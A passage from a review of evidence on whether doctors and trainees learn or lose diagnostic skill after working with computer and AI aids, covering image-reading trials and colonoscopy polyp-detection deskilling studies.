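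The most useful result for teaching comes from de Dombal's own group. De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam (1991), in *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care*, compared types of support at two hospitals over periods covering 12,506 patients. Forms with live computer advice worked better than forms alone, and forms with a computer-based teaching package worked at least as well as forms with live advice. Doctors could apparently get the benefit by studying with the computer beforehand and then seeing patients without its predictions. However, they still had the form and the groups were not randomised, so the study does not cleanly measure a learning effect.

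Together, the studies most strongly support the form, which made an inexperienced doctor ask every question and commit to an answer. Feedback probably helped too. The live prediction may also have helped, but the only randomised trial found little evidence that it did.

### After the computer was gone

In an early Leeds trial with 552 patients, the doctors' own diagnoses improved markedly while the study was running. The share of inflamed appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, and surgeons opened fewer abdomens unnecessarily. After the trial closed in August 1972, both rates moved back towards their earlier levels. Later reports from hospitals using the system describe a similar reversal when the computer was unavailable, even though doctors were still filling in the forms. This suggests that the forms were not the only cause of the improvement.

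These rates are for whole hospitals, so they don't show that the doctors learned nothing lasting. British house surgeons usually changed jobs every six months, so many of the doctors treating patients after a trial would not have taken part in it. Hospitals that lost the computer often lost the project staff and the regular reviews too. To find out whether individual doctors had kept the skill, researchers would have needed to follow them to their next posts and test them there.

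Most hospitals did not keep the system long enough to find out. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) reports that seven health districts in north-west England introduced it in 1987 and only two were still using it routinely after 12 months. Liu and colleagues note that use at another hospital fell from 64% of cases to 10% as interest faded, and they calculated that a paper checklist would probably be at least 100 times as cost-effective as the computer.

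Today's language-model assistants still give a ranked list of diagnoses and, like Iliad, can play a simulated patient. They cover far more of medicine, and nobody has to write the rules by hand. In ordinary use, though, a chatbot does not ask for a standard set of findings or for the resident's own diagnosis before it answers. It also does not usually receive the patient's final diagnosis weeks later, whereas the Leeds project staff found this out for every case. Some teachers have brought back parts of the older method. In *Enhancing Diagnostic Reasoning in Third Year Medical Students*, students read a difficult case and rank ten possible diseases themselves, and a language model helps assess their reasoning.

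## Reading medical images alone after practising with AI

Image reading suits experiments on learning because researchers can switch off the AI detector and give trainees new scans with known answers. Several teams have done this with students and residents since 2020. Some found that practising with AI improved trainees' later unaided reading, and others found no difference.

### Early trials with hip fractures and chest X-rays

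In *Artificial intelligence-based education assists medical students' interpretation of hip fracture*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied fifth-year medical students in Taiwan. Their detector, HipGuide, laid a heatmap over the part of a pelvic X-ray where a fracture was likely. A coin toss decided which students would use it, and 30 students finished the trial. All 30 read 100 X-rays unaided at the start and another 100 unaided two weeks later. Halfway between the tests, the AI group also read 100 X-rays with heatmaps.

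The AI group scored 75.7% at first, 88.9% with the heatmaps and 84.9% on the final unaided test, an overall gain of 9.2 points. The comparison group went from 75.9% to 78.7%, a gain of 2.8 points. The difference in gains just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042), but the final scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.141).

A bigger problem is that the AI group read 300 X-rays and the comparison group read only 200. The comparison group should have read the other 100 too, without heatmaps.

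A 2023 trial with eight radiology residents compared practising with AI to practising alone. The residents looked for five abnormalities on 500 chest X-rays: a collapsed lung, fluid around the lung, filled air spaces, masses in the middle of the chest, and lung nodules. They first read 150 X-rays alone. The researchers then divided them into two groups of similar skill and experience. One group read the next 200 with computer-aided detection (CADe) software as a second reader, which normally means the software shows its marks after the doctor has looked at the image. The other group read the same 200 alone. Both groups then read the final 150 without the software.

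With the software on, residents found 53% of the abnormalities and raised fewer false alarms than the comparison group, which found 43%. With it off, residents found 44% and the comparison group found 46%, and both groups correctly identified 90% of the normal findings as normal. Practising with the software had no visible effect on how well residents read images alone.

The comparison group hardly improved either. The eight residents had room to improve, with a median sensitivity of 43% at the start, but reading hundreds of X-rays without a teacher's corrections seems to have taught them very little, with or without the software's marks.

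### Two larger experiments on lung cancer

Much larger experiments followed. In *Tool and tutor?* (2025, fifth version), He, Li and colleagues studied 576 medical trainees at a teaching hospital in China, all of them new to diagnosis from scans. After a one-hour lecture and then a 25-minute video workshop in which an instructor went through ten real cases, participants judged whether each of 30 chest CT scans showed a benign or malignant nodule. Tissue removed in surgery had confirmed the cancers, and three years without significant change had confirmed the benign nodules. The AI, built by the company LinkDoc, classified 25 of the 30 correctly (83%).

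In their first experiment, He and colleagues randomly assigned 336 participants to four groups of 84. One group had AI only in the workshop, one only while reading the 30 scans, one in both phases and one in neither. In the AI workshop, each case came with a green outline around the nodule, a probability of cancer and seven features of the nodule, including its volume, location and density on the scan.

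| AI in the workshop | AI while reading | All scans correct | Cancers caught | Benign nodules recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68% | 79% | 57% |
| No | Yes | 75% | 71% | 80% |
| Yes | No | 71% | 75% | 67% |
| Yes | Yes | 81% | 83% | 79% |

Half of the scans showed cancer, so the last column can be calculated from the two before it. The learning effect is the difference in accuracy between the two groups that read without AI, 71% against 68%. The unrounded difference is 3.2 points (confidence interval 0.2 to 6.3), or about one more correct scan in 30. Participants who had AI in the workshop also judged their own accuracy better. Their average confidence differed from their accuracy by about 10 points, compared with 14 points in the group that never had AI.

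The 81% is the highest score, but it is an aided one, so it is not evidence of learning.

The workshop-only group was more accurate overall because it recognised about ten percentage points more benign nodules. It also caught about four points fewer cancers, though that fall could be due to chance. The group with AI only while reading caught eight points fewer cancers than the group without AI, a fall too large to put down to chance. Only the group with AI in both phases caught at least as many cancers as the group without AI. A department that looked only at overall accuracy would not notice these differences in cancer detection, and a missed lung cancer is usually much worse for a patient than an unnecessary follow-up scan.

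Participants who had seen AI in the workshop later rejected its correct advice in 16% of cases, compared with 23% for those who first met it while reading images. Both groups rejected wrong advice about two-thirds of the time. Having AI in the workshop therefore reduced under-reliance but did not noticeably change how often participants caught the AI's errors.

He and colleagues make the stronger claim that the workshop taught people when to override the AI. They base this on a second analysis, which treats the AI as calling a nodule malignant only if it gave a probability of at least 95%. By that standard, participants from the AI workshop overrode wrong advice in 81% of cases, against 71% for the others. This is weak evidence that they had learned to recognise the AI's mistakes, because participants saw the probability itself. Someone who saw a cancer marked as 80% likely to be malignant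 and answered "malignant" would count as having overridden the AI.

The second experiment tested whether people can learn from AI simply by using it. It had 240 new participants in three groups. One group read all 30 scans alone. Another attended the same ordinary workshop, then read the first 15 scans with the full AI display and the last 15 without it. On the last 15, this second group was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the group that had never had AI.

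The 10-point learning effect is about three times that of the AI workshop, even though critics expect this kind of AI use to prevent learning. Participants may have learned more because they had to commit to a diagnosis and a confidence rating for every scan, whereas those in the workshop watched an instructor. The AI display also gave them some feedback on whether their own impression was sound. The comparison group seems to have had no such feedback on its first 15 scans, so the 10 points probably overstate what AI would add to ordinary supervised training.

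### Learning the same mistakes

Hospitals often rely on a second doctor to catch what the first one missed. This works poorly if both doctors make the same mistakes, which could happen if they learned from the same AI.

He and colleagues took each scan that a participant got wrong and counted how many others in the same group also got it wrong. The average was 47 people in the group without AI, 41 in the group with AI in the workshop only, 26 in the group with AI only while reading, and 21 in the group with AI in both phases. Some of the decrease is automatic, because when a group makes fewer errors overall, fewer people tend to get the same scan wrong.

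The researchers also simulated panels of three participants who decided by majority vote. Panels from the group without AI were right 70.5% of the time. They would have been right 75.6% of the time if their members' errors had been unrelated, so shared errors lowered their accuracy by 5.1 percentage points. For panels whose members had AI in the workshop only, the figures were 73.3% and 79.7%, a reduction of 6.4 points. Workshop AI made individuals more accurate, but they were still wrong about many of the same scans. For panels whose members had AI only while reading, the reduction was 2.3 points.

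The second experiment was more encouraging, as practising on 15 scans with AI reduced shared errors on the later unaided scans. Learning from a single AI system therefore does not have to lead everyone to make the same errors. The two experiments may have had different results because people used the AI differently. Watching one instructor explain ten annotated scans could leave everyone with much the same rule, while working through cases lets each person test their own.

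Trainees might also pick up an AI system's general tendencies. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving breast ultrasonography education*, ran one-day courses in Uzbekistan for 42 readers, including trainees, radiologists and technologists. The readers studied definitions and 60 breast ultrasound images, each with its diagnosis and the output of CadAI-B, a commercial detector. Working without AI and using a standard scale of suspicion, they caught 66.5% of cancers before the course and 88.7% after it. But the share of images without cancer that they correctly cleared fell from 66.4% to 48.1%.

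The detector correctly identified 94% of the cancers but only 56% of the harmless images. The readers had moved towards its pattern of frequent false alarms, and their overall ability to separate cancers from harmless images did not improve significantly on this scale. It improved modestly when they answered only "cancer" or "not cancer".

This could be a mild case of mis-skilling, but the AI may not have caused it. More than half of the teaching images showed cancer, which could itself have made the readers more suspicious. Lee and colleagues also had no comparison group, and they tested the readers on the same 60 images before and after the course. Still, these readers became more inclined to call a lump suspicious, whereas the lung-cancer participants became less inclined to call a nodule malignant. A study that reports only accuracy, or only cancers caught, can miss such a change.

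### A training study that left the AI on

The title of *Upskilling or deskilling?*, a study from Brescia in Italy, suggests that it measured lasting skill. Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) asked eight radiology residents to score the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays, on a scale from 0 to 18. Each resident scored 50 X-rays without AI, 50 with the option of calling up scores from an AI system called BS-Net, and 50 with its scores on the screen from the start. When they had the choice, residents called up the AI's scores for 70% of the X-rays.

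The eight readers' scores were closer to the expert consensus when AI was available. The readers also agreed with each other more, with a coefficient of 0.67 without AI, 0.79 with optional AI and 0.81 with the AI scores always visible, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both are effects of having AI assistance, and readers who see the same suggested score will tend to agree more even if none of them has learned anything.

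Savardi and colleagues also examined what happened when BS-Net was wrong. Five experts had decided that an error of up to 2 points was acceptable. When the AI was wrong by 2 to 3 points, the residents' errors grew roughly in step with the AI's. When the AI's error passed 3 points, the residents' errors stopped growing and averaged 2.9 points when the AI was optional and 2.75 when its scores were always visible.

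Residents evidently noticed the worst suggestions and did not fully follow them. But their scores on those X-rays were, on average, outside the range the experts accepted, and they seem to have adopted many of the AI's moderate errors. This is useful evidence about deference while using the AI, but it cannot show whether residents resisted the worst suggestions because of anything the AI had taught them, or how well they would score X-rays a month after losing access to it.

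Li and colleagues point out the same gap in a study of RADHawk, which recommends reference material to trainees in children's radiology. Trainees with access finished each report 162 seconds sooner and reported more accurately, but the researchers did not test them after taking the program away.

### Possible reasons for the different results

The chest X-ray residents lost all of their advantage when the software was turned off, while the lung-cancer participants kept some of theirs. The simplest explanation is sample size. The X-ray trial had four residents in each group, and before it began the eight residents' individual sensitivities ranged from 35% to 57%. With that much variation, a modest learning effect could easily go undetected. Even with 84 people in a group, He and colleagues could only just distinguish the workshop's 3-point gain from zero.

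The statistical analysis in the X-ray trial also treated every finding as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The AI group finished slightly behind, so the trial is reasonable evidence against a large lasting benefit, but it does not rule out a small one.

Experience may matter too. The lung-cancer participants were beginners, and a beginner can improve a lot by learning one or two useful signs. Dental studies fit this explanation fairly well. The students in the caries trial by Alkattan and colleagues had already passed their radiology courses. On the unaided test a day after training, those who had trained with AI scored 27.7 out of 60 and those who had trained without it scored 27.4, both slightly below their starting scores.

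Alkattan and colleagues compare this result with two earlier dental studies. Schropp and colleagues, whose students had clinical experience, also found no benefit. Ayan and colleagues found that students who had never studied dental radiology were more accurate after AI training. But Alkattan and colleagues also list that study among those that focused on students' performance with AI available, so it may not show learning. In the hip-fracture trial, the students with the lowest starting scores gained the most from AI. Some of that gain may be chance, because people who do unusually badly on one test tend to do better on the next.

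But experience cannot be the whole explanation. The X-ray residents missed more than half of the abnormalities at the start, so they had plenty left to learn. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found the clearer benefit in the more experienced of two groups. The researchers randomly assigned 12 beginners and 12 radiologists with one to three years' experience to learn with or without an AI system how to recognise cleft lip and palate on ultrasound. The system drew boxes around the lip, gum ridge and palate and suggested a diagnosis.

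Each week for four weeks, participants studied 20 cases and then took an exam, apparently without AI, that included 100 new cases. Radiologists who trained with AI got 97.1% of the new cases right, against 95.8% for those who trained without it, a small but statistically significant difference. Beginners scored 90.9% after training with AI and 89.5% after training without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The first exam came after the first training session, so there are no earlier scores to show whether the groups of six started out equally good.

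Another possible explanation is the number of things participants had to learn. The lung-cancer participants judged only whether the nodule in each scan was benign or malignant, while the X-ray residents had to search the whole chest for five problems. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* offers a similar explanation for a trial by Dao and colleagues, in which medical students who used AI on chest X-rays did no better than a comparison group. The software in that trial looked for several findings and was less accurate than the hip-fracture detector, and the students practised on only 15 X-rays.

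Searching may be harder to learn from marks than classifying is. A trainee can quickly learn what a malignant nodule looks like, but learning to check every part of every image probably takes much longer. The small number of cases doesn't fully explain the result, because 15 aided scans were enough to produce a gain in the second lung-cancer experiment, and the 200 X-rays the eight residents practised on contained about 200 abnormal findings.

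The most useful explanation for teachers is what the AI displays. A bare mark shows a resident where there may be something. The lung-cancer display also gave measurements that a trainee could connect with the diagnosis, and an instructor went through the cases in the workshop.

The 12-resident trial that Li and colleagues describe tested training in breast ultrasound and supports the same conclusion. Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *The application of computer-aided diagnosis in Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System*, randomly assigned four Chinese residents to each of three groups. Each resident spent 20 hours over a month studying 100 cases with known diagnoses. One group used experts' written descriptions. Another used AI-SONIC, software that scores a lump's shape, margin and four other features. The third had about three hours of face-to-face teaching from experts and otherwise studied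 alone.

The groups started with scores of 28 to 32 out of 100. On 50 new cases, apparently with the software off, residents who had studied from written descriptions scored 38, those who had studied with AI-SONIC scored 52 and those taught by experts scored 54. Every group knew the true diagnoses, so knowing them cannot explain the gap between 38 and 52. Seeing a score for each feature may have helped residents understand why a lump was suspicious. This is weak evidence because each group had only four residents. The scores also measured how well residents matched the experts' grades of suspicion, not how well they separated cancers from benign lumps.

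The dental trial does not necessarily count against this explanation, although an instructor taught that session too and the students' accuracy did not improve. The software outlined areas of suspected decay but did not grade its depth, which the test asked students to do on a six-step scale. Students may have learned something about where decay occurs and then been tested on a different skill.

The hip-fracture trial fits less well, since its students had only a heatmap and still improved. The 100 extra X-rays make it hard to know how much weight to give that result.

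### How soon the researchers tested

All of these tests came soon after practice. The lung-cancer participants read their last 15 scans right after the aided ones, while the dental students were tested a day later and the hip-fracture students a week later. Timing therefore does not easily explain why the trials disagree. But the positive results show only short-term gains, and nobody knows whether the 10-point gain in lung-cancer reading would have lasted a month.

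Testing people immediately could also make AI look worse than it is, if they need time to readjust to working alone. *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* suggests that this can happen. Before using AI for chest CT, three senior radiologists had reported at least one lung nodule in 37.8% of 980 scans. They then used AI routinely for about 26 months. When they stopped and reread the same scans without it, they reported nodules in 26.5%. After three months without AI, they read the scans a third time and reported nodules in 43.2%.

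Most of the change involved nodules of 5 mm or less. The drop could be short-lived deskilling. It could also be a habit of leaving the smallest nodules to the software, which the radiologists lost once they were used to working alone.

The study has no independent record of which nodules were real, so the higher final figure may include more false alarms. The radiologists had also seen the scans before, and rereading old scans for research is different from reporting on patients. Their recovery is not very reassuring for trainees, who may have no earlier skill to recover. Studies of polyp detection during colonoscopy raise the same problem.

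### When practice with AI carries over

The best evidence that trainees can learn from AI comes from beginners who had one clear question to answer about each image. They saw the relevant features as well as a mark or a verdict, and they diagnosed many cases themselves. A short period of this practice with AI improved their reading of new scans without it. The improvement was small after a taught workshop and larger after hands-on use. Both comparisons were with people who had no AI and apparently little feedback.

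No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time. A trial could give residents the same X-rays with either bare marks or explained marks, or ask one group to look for a single abnormality and another to look for five. Until then, the explained display is a plausible but unproven cause of the better results. It would also help to include a group that gets the correct answers from a teacher or an answer key. If that group improved as much as the residents using AI, the benefit would come from feedback, which AI can provide cheaply but other sources can provide too.

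Long-term retention is the largest gap in the evidence. Li and colleagues call for researchers to test trainees on new cases without AI and to check whether gains last six to twelve months after training ends. They also describe a multicentre trial of thyroid ultrasound in which residents trained with AI were more accurate over 18 months than conventionally trained residents, but they do not make clear whether the AI was off during the tests. Residents who took the liver-ultrasound course without AI showed no significant loss three months later.

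The training experiments lasted a month at most, and the trainees had usually had some ordinary teaching first. None of the experiments tested the risk of never-skilling in residents who work from the start with a detector that is always on.

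## Finding polyps in colonoscopy during and after AI use

Some hospitals have used detection software in colonoscopy for years and already record how often their doctors find polyps, so researchers can study the software's effects over a longer period than in the training experiments with X-rays and scans. Several teams have used these records to study how endoscopists, the doctors who do colonoscopies, perform when the software is off.

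During a colonoscopy, the endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel and looks for polyps while pulling it back out. Computer-aided detection (CADe) draws a box on the screen around any spot that looks like a polyp. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Olympus's ENDO-AID, which uses a green box. Some systems also sound an alert, which some endoscopists find more disturbing than the box. The endoscopist then decides whether the spot is a polyp or a false alarm.

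Endoscopists miss some polyps because a fold in the bowel hides them, and others because they don't recognise them on the screen. AI software can only mark what the camera shows, so it directly helps only with the second problem.

### Why the detection rate matters

The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas. It also cites evidence that each extra percentage point of ADR is associated with about a 3% lower relative risk of a cancer appearing before the next colonoscopy. The minimum ADR for screening is 35% in American guidelines and 25% in European ones.

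The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is a crude measure, since one tiny adenoma counts as much as five large ones. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest that ADR predicts cancer mainly because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. If so, software could raise ADR by pointing out tiny adenomas without making the inspection more thorough, and patients might benefit less than the higher rate implies.

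### Where a trainee looks

Endoscopists who find many polyps seem to search the whole picture. *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy*, a review, describes a study in which 18 endoscopists wore eye-tracking glasses during two minutes of withdrawal. Those who looked more towards the edges tended to find more polyps. According to *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection*, endoscopists may need to rest their eyes on a polyp for at least a tenth of a second to recognise it, so those whose gaze jumps around can miss small ones.

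Constant marking could change these habits. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes an experiment with colonoscopy videos in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when CADe was on. A trainee who learned with CADe on might wait for a box to appear instead of learning to search the edges and folds. The experiment did not test this, because it did not measure how people searched after using the software.

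Orzeszko and colleagues think the boxes could have the opposite effect, because a trainee who has to check every false alarm might develop a habit of looking closely that lasts after training.

### Detection with the software on

Trainees find more adenomas while CADe is running. Altal and colleagues combined five randomised trials covering 3,158 patients, four in trainees and one in independent endoscopists with fewer than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Patients were 1.17 times as likely to have an adenoma found with CADe as without it (confidence interval 1.07 to 1.29), or about one extra patient with a detected adenoma for every 15 colonoscopies.

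The clearest of the five results comes from a Hong Kong trial by Lau and colleagues, in which 22 junior endoscopists examined 766 patients. The adenoma detection rate was 57.5% with ENDO-AID and 44.5% without it. Endoscopists with fewer than 200 previous colonoscopies gained the most, detecting adenomas in 60.0% of patients with ENDO-AID and 41.9% without it. But much of the overall gain was in adenomas under 5 mm, and the trainees also removed more tissue that turned out not to be precancerous when they used ENDO-AID (52.1% against 35.0%).

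Advanced adenomas are large or have features that make cancer more likely. Across the three trials that reported them, endoscopists found them in 9.0% of patients when using CADe and 9.3% without it. These trials had too few advanced adenomas to rule out a useful gain or a loss. Altal and colleagues calculate that a future trial in a similar setting could plausibly find anything from a slight fall in ADR to a 46% relative increase.

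It is not clear that beginners benefit more than experts. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial with 795 patients, ADR was 59.1% with AI and 46.6% without. The gain was statistically significant among endoscopists who had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies but not among those who had performed fewer.

All of these are assistance effects. None of the five trials that Altal and colleagues combined tested the endoscopists afterwards without CADe.

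### A fall in unaided detection in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years' experience on average. The centres introduced the AI software ENDO-AID in late 2021 for a trial in which it was on some days and off others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with those done on "off" days in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the software.

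The adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, so any additional adenomas they missed seem to have been mostly smaller or lower-risk.

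ADR fell from 39.7% to 27.6% at the centre with the highest starting rate but hardly changed at the centre with the lowest. The five female endoscopists did about a quarter of the later colonoscopies but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the missing 39 patients. Their ADR fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 men, it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. As Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge, unusually high rates tend to come down when measured again, so part of the overall fall may not be due to AI.

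In the same later months, colonoscopies done with the software on had an ADR of 25.3%. That was 2.9 percentage points higher than on the "off" days and 3.1 points lower than in the months before AI use began, although the second difference could be due to chance.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier trials overestimated the benefit of AI because the doctors performing the unaided colonoscopies had already become less careful from using AI. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

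### Criticisms and the researchers' replies

The most serious criticism concerns workload. The centres did 795 eligible colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre that tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

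Budzyń and colleagues had already listed the extra work as a possible confounder. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. This could have changed the kind of patient they saw as well as the pace of work.

The later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger, and younger people tend to have fewer. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before AI. The adjustment could not account for a busier schedule, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients. Zhou adds that the study had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel on the way out. Data showing shorter inspections in the later months would have supported the workload explanation.

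The low ADR with AI on also makes a change in workload or patients more plausible. If doctors had only become less careful when searching without the boxes, ADR on days with AI should have been at least as high as before, assuming the software helped as much as it did in most trials, but it was lower. Doctors might have become less careful on both kinds of day, but heavier workloads or patients with fewer adenomas would explain the figures just as well.

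Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They accept that behaviour changed but question whether the change was harmful, calling it "skill reallocation". They suggest that endoscopists may watch each frame less closely because the software checks it, and spend more effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. That could be beneficial, provided that hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails. But Budzyń and colleagues did not measure how well endoscopists exposed the bowel, and the 25.3% ADR with AI is no evidence that patients benefited from such a shift.

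In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry more about trainees, who might never develop a good search pattern. They also point out that the study's ADR left out sessile serrated lesions, which are flat, easily missed polyps that can become cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed in their reply that the loss could be greater for these lesions and that trainees need to be studied in separate trials. They cited evidence that automation weakens pilots' manual flying skills, but described their own study as hypothesis-generating rather than definitive. They gave no new data on workload. The reply was more cautious than Romańczyk's comment in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* that the results were "concerning".

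### Three years of mixed use in Japan

A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no such fall. It followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. Half of the rooms had CADe, so doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients from the CADe rooms with 2,356 similar patients from the other rooms. They tracked detection with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises when results are above a target and falls when they are below it.

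In the rooms without the software, endoscopists improved over time if their adenoma detection rate (ADR) had been at least 25% before it arrived. Those who had started below 25% showed no significant change.

This is reassuring about experienced doctors, but it cannot show that CADe taught them anything, because everyone had access to it and three years of practice or other changes at the hospital could have produced the same improvement. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, notes that developers of the CADe system were among its authors. The study also excluded patients whom novices had examined, so it provides little evidence about trainees.

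Henry and East noticed that doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without CADe and 16 in the rooms with it. Doctors also found more large adenomas in the rooms without it. Henry and East suggest that the boxes may draw attention to trivial polyps and away from dangerous ones.

In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues answer that the numbers were small and the cancers averaged about 2 cm, so a doctor would be unlikely to overlook them with or without CADe. They think the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching missed. That is plausible, but such differences would also make the study's other comparisons between rooms less reliable.

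### Before, during and after CADe in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 endoscopists who worked first without CADe, then with a system called GI Genius, then without it again. They did 5,013 colonoscopies in all. Seven were inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. Yuichi Mori, the senior author of the Polish study, also co-wrote this one.

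The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, instead of measuring ADR. The endoscopist judged polyp size by eye against an instrument. This measure does not need a pathologist's report, but it excludes the small polyps that CADe is best at finding.

| Endoscopists | Before CADe | With CADe | After CADe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
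| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group's rise to 39.5% was statistically significant after adjustment for differences between patients. Its final rate of 36.3%, with more than half of that gain retained, overstates the lasting improvement. Three of the seven, all with below-average rates, did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, so those with higher rates counted for more. If each of the seven had done the same share of the group's colonoscopies as at the start, the final rate would have been about 30%.

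Using a statistical model that accounts for differences between endoscopists, the researchers likewise found almost no change between the first and last phases (odds ratio 1.03, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). With a starting rate of 31.9%, that interval corresponds to a final rate of roughly 27% to 39%. The study therefore can't rule out a loss of about 5 percentage points, slightly smaller than the Polish loss, or a gain of nearly 7, slightly smaller than the gain during CADe use.

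Even a true change of zero would be hard to interpret. On average, the inexperienced endoscopists' last phase came about 17 months after their first, and they might have improved in that time without AI. If so, a flat result could mean that CADe held them back, a form of never-skilling. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' ADR stayed level after their first 300 colonoscopies, while Altal and colleagues cite one in which trainees' adenoma miss rate kept falling until about 450. There was no comparison group to show which pattern these seven would have followed without AI.

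### Endoscopists who trained with CADe

At a single Polish centre, Orzeszko and colleagues retrospectively compared three endoscopists who had trained with ENDO-AID with three who had trained without it. All six had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The study compared the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each endoscopist did without AI after training, so the difference between the groups is an estimate of a learning effect.

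The adenoma detection rate was 35.5% in the AI-trained group and 30.3% in the other group. The AI-trained endoscopists also found more sessile lesions (12.5% against 7.1%), the opposite of what Levartovsky and Kopylov feared. Their typical withdrawal time was 9 minutes, compared with 8 for the other group, but withdrawal times were missing for 38% of patients.

The extra minute fits the idea that checking the AI's boxes teaches people to look more carefully. But the three might already have been slower and more careful, or had mentors who insisted on careful inspection. Nobody assigned them at random, and the researchers had no record of their ADR during training. If longer inspection explains the result, supervisors could also teach it without AI by timing withdrawals.

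The confidence interval for the ADR gap, 2.9 to 7.6 points, looks more precise than it is, because the study included 6,000 patients but only six endoscopists, whose ability varies. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier work in which trainees' ADRs ranged from 14% to 36%. If endoscopists' true rates have a standard deviation of 6 points, two groups of three would differ by at least the observed gap in more than a quarter of cases, even if the training had no effect.

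### Why the results differ

| Study | Endoscopists | When they worked without AI | Comparison | Unaided result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | Between days with AI, for about three months | Same doctors before AI | ADR fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues | No novices | In rooms without AI, over three years | Change over time | No decline |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 inexperienced, 6 experienced | After AI was gone | Same doctors before AI | No significant change in finding polyps of 5 mm or more |
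| Orzeszko and colleagues | 6 newly trained | First 1,000 colonoscopies after training | Doctors trained without AI | ADR 35.5% against 30.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains why they did not find the drop seen in Poland. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have kept waiting for its boxes when working without it, a habit that could fade once the software is gone. The radiologists who reported fewer lung nodules just after stopping AI, and more three months later, fit this pattern. But the Japanese endoscopists also switched between AI and unaided work without getting worse, so timing can't be the whole explanation.

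The choice of outcome may also matter. Any drop in detection in Poland seems to have been mostly in lower-risk adenomas, many of which are small. The same drop in Norway could have gone unnoticed because the researchers there counted only polyps of at least 5 mm.

The drop in unaided detection in the Polish study is a reason to keep checking how well experienced doctors detect polyps without AI. But it is weak evidence that AI caused them to lose skill, and it is not direct evidence about trainees. The editorial on the Japanese study describes the drop as larger among less experienced endoscopists, but all 19 doctors in the Polish study were highly experienced. The evidence on people still learning comes from only seven endoscopists in Norway and three AI-trained ones in Poland. It doesn't show that CADe harms their unaided detection, and the one favourable result could easily be due to who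 those three were.

### A decisive trial in trainees

Altal and colleagues propose randomly assigning trainees to train with or without CADe, then testing them all during a planned period without it. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works under both conditions. A crossover trial could detect a temporary change in experienced doctors' habits, but it is less suitable for trainees because they can't unlearn what they learned in the first half.

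The trial could begin by measuring each trainee's unaided ADR once they can handle the colonoscope safely. One group would then train with CADe always on and the other without it, and both would do the same number of colonoscopies under similar supervision. Afterwards, both groups would work without CADe for several months. Comparing their ADR in the first weeks with that in the later months would show whether any drop came from a passing habit or a lasting lack of skill.

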